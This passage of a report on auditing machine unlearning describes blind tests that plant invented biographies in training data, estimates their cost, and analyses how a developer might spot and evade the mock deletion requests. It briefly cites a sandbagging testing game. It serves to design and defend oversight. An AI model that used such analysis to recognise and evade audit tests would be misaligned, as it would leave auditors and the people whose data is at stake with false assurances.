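| Retraining on some real facts and asking about others | The developer suppressed the facts | Some support for removal, but without matched controls |
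| Planting facts by fine-tuning, then unlearning them | The method is poor | Weak support for the method |

As working rules for the first test, Zhang and colleagues say the text should be long (two or three sentences, for example) and hard to predict, and the prompt should be short or random-looking so that it can't contain the answer.

The second test uses personal data that is already nearly random. If a phone company assigned the last six digits of Ilse's number at random, an auditor can rank the real digits among the million possibilities. If they rank in the top 10,000, the false alarm rate is at most 1%, just as it would be for a planted number. The test doesn't work for a home town, because home towns aren't assigned at random.

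Zhang and colleagues find problems with two of the more careful ways to construct controls afterwards. One compares texts published just before the model's training data ends with texts published just after. But the stated end date may be wrong, or the developer may have copied that website a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data. The other compares a published article with the author's unpublished drafts, but the final version is usually more polished, and other websites may have quoted it.

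The auditor of such a model can therefore write "we found the address" or "we didn't find it with these methods and this much effort", but has no basis for writing "removed to within 5 points". The developer can allow a stronger verdict on its next model by letting a registrar plant facts in it.

### What it would cost

These are rough estimates for the design with 1,800 people.

| Item | Assumption | Estimate |
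|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 1,300 people, 64 copies each, 100 tokens per copy | 8.3 million tokens, or 0.0017% of a 500-billion-token run |
| Retraining one model | 600 facts, 72 passes in total, a trillion weights | About 70 chip-hours |
| Testers | Same pace as the sandbagging game, 240 hours for five models | About 150 hours for three models |
| Registrar | Houston's suggested minimum for a blind programme | Two full-time staff |

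The 72 passes follow Deeb and Roger, who ran their 36 passes on two splits of the facts. The chip-hours are calculated at a sustained 100 trillion operations a second per chip, and exclude loading and questioning the model. If the training run cost $100 million, the planted text would add about $1,700. A larger run would need more copies, but their share of the training data would stay about the same if only relative frequency matters.

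People cost more than computing, and a reference panel to measure the testers' error rates could cost more than either. Wei and colleagues used 200,000 GPU-hours for their whole project, which trained about 20 models much smaller than commercial ones. At $2 an hour, that is $400,000. But the panel could serve many audits as long as its answers stay secret.

Time may be the main obstacle. The registrar has to plant the facts before training, so the first verdict would come months after a developer agreed to take part.

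### Does planting pollute the training data?

A developer that spends a lot of money removing junk from its training data may object to a regulator putting some back, but the amount is tiny. Wei and colleagues planted a share about ten times as large and found no loss of general ability. They cite earlier work in which a model's performance could drop significantly when repeated text exceeded 3% of the data.

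The type of text the registrar plants matters more than the amount. Wei and colleagues also planted questions from standard tests, and the models got worse at unseen questions from one of them, WinoGrande. In *Train Once, Answer All*, changing the amount of text from one test also changed the scores on others. Invented biographies seem safer. Wei and colleagues trained small models with only one type of planted text each, and each behaved much like the model trained with all the types, so the types hardly interfered with one another.

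A model that has learned about 200 invented people and is supposed to remember them will sometimes mention one as if the person were real. That's a small harm, but the registrar should use only dull facts that nobody would act on, and publish the invented names once the audit is over.

### Will developers learn to spot the tests?

Developers will probably spot some of the tests. Houston's analysts noticed mock blood samples that arrived together with consecutive case numbers, and one fingerprint examiner saw the Quality Division's name in the record of who had handled the evidence. Deletion requests that all arrive on the same day from the same email provider would be just as obvious. A developer can also search its training data for the name in a request. If it finds dozens of similar profiles and no other trace of the person, it has probably found a test.

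The damage depends on how many it spots. Say the developer removes every fact it recognises as a test and leaves a share s of the others in the model. If it recognises a share d of the tests, the audit will measure

(1 − d) × s

With s = 20%, spotting 6% of the tests (about Houston's rate) lowers the measured figure only to 18.8%. Spotting 90% lowers it to 2%, which would make the audit badly misleading.

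Axelsson suggests measuring how well the blinding worked. Before opening the list, the registrar could give the unlearning staff a mixture of real and mock requests and ask them to pick out the mock ones. If they do no better than chance, the blinding probably worked, though dishonest staff could pretend not to know. An auditor inside the company can make cheating harder by checking that the developer unlearns all requests in the same batch, with the same settings. The developer would then have to run a second procedure in front of the auditor to treat the mock requests differently.
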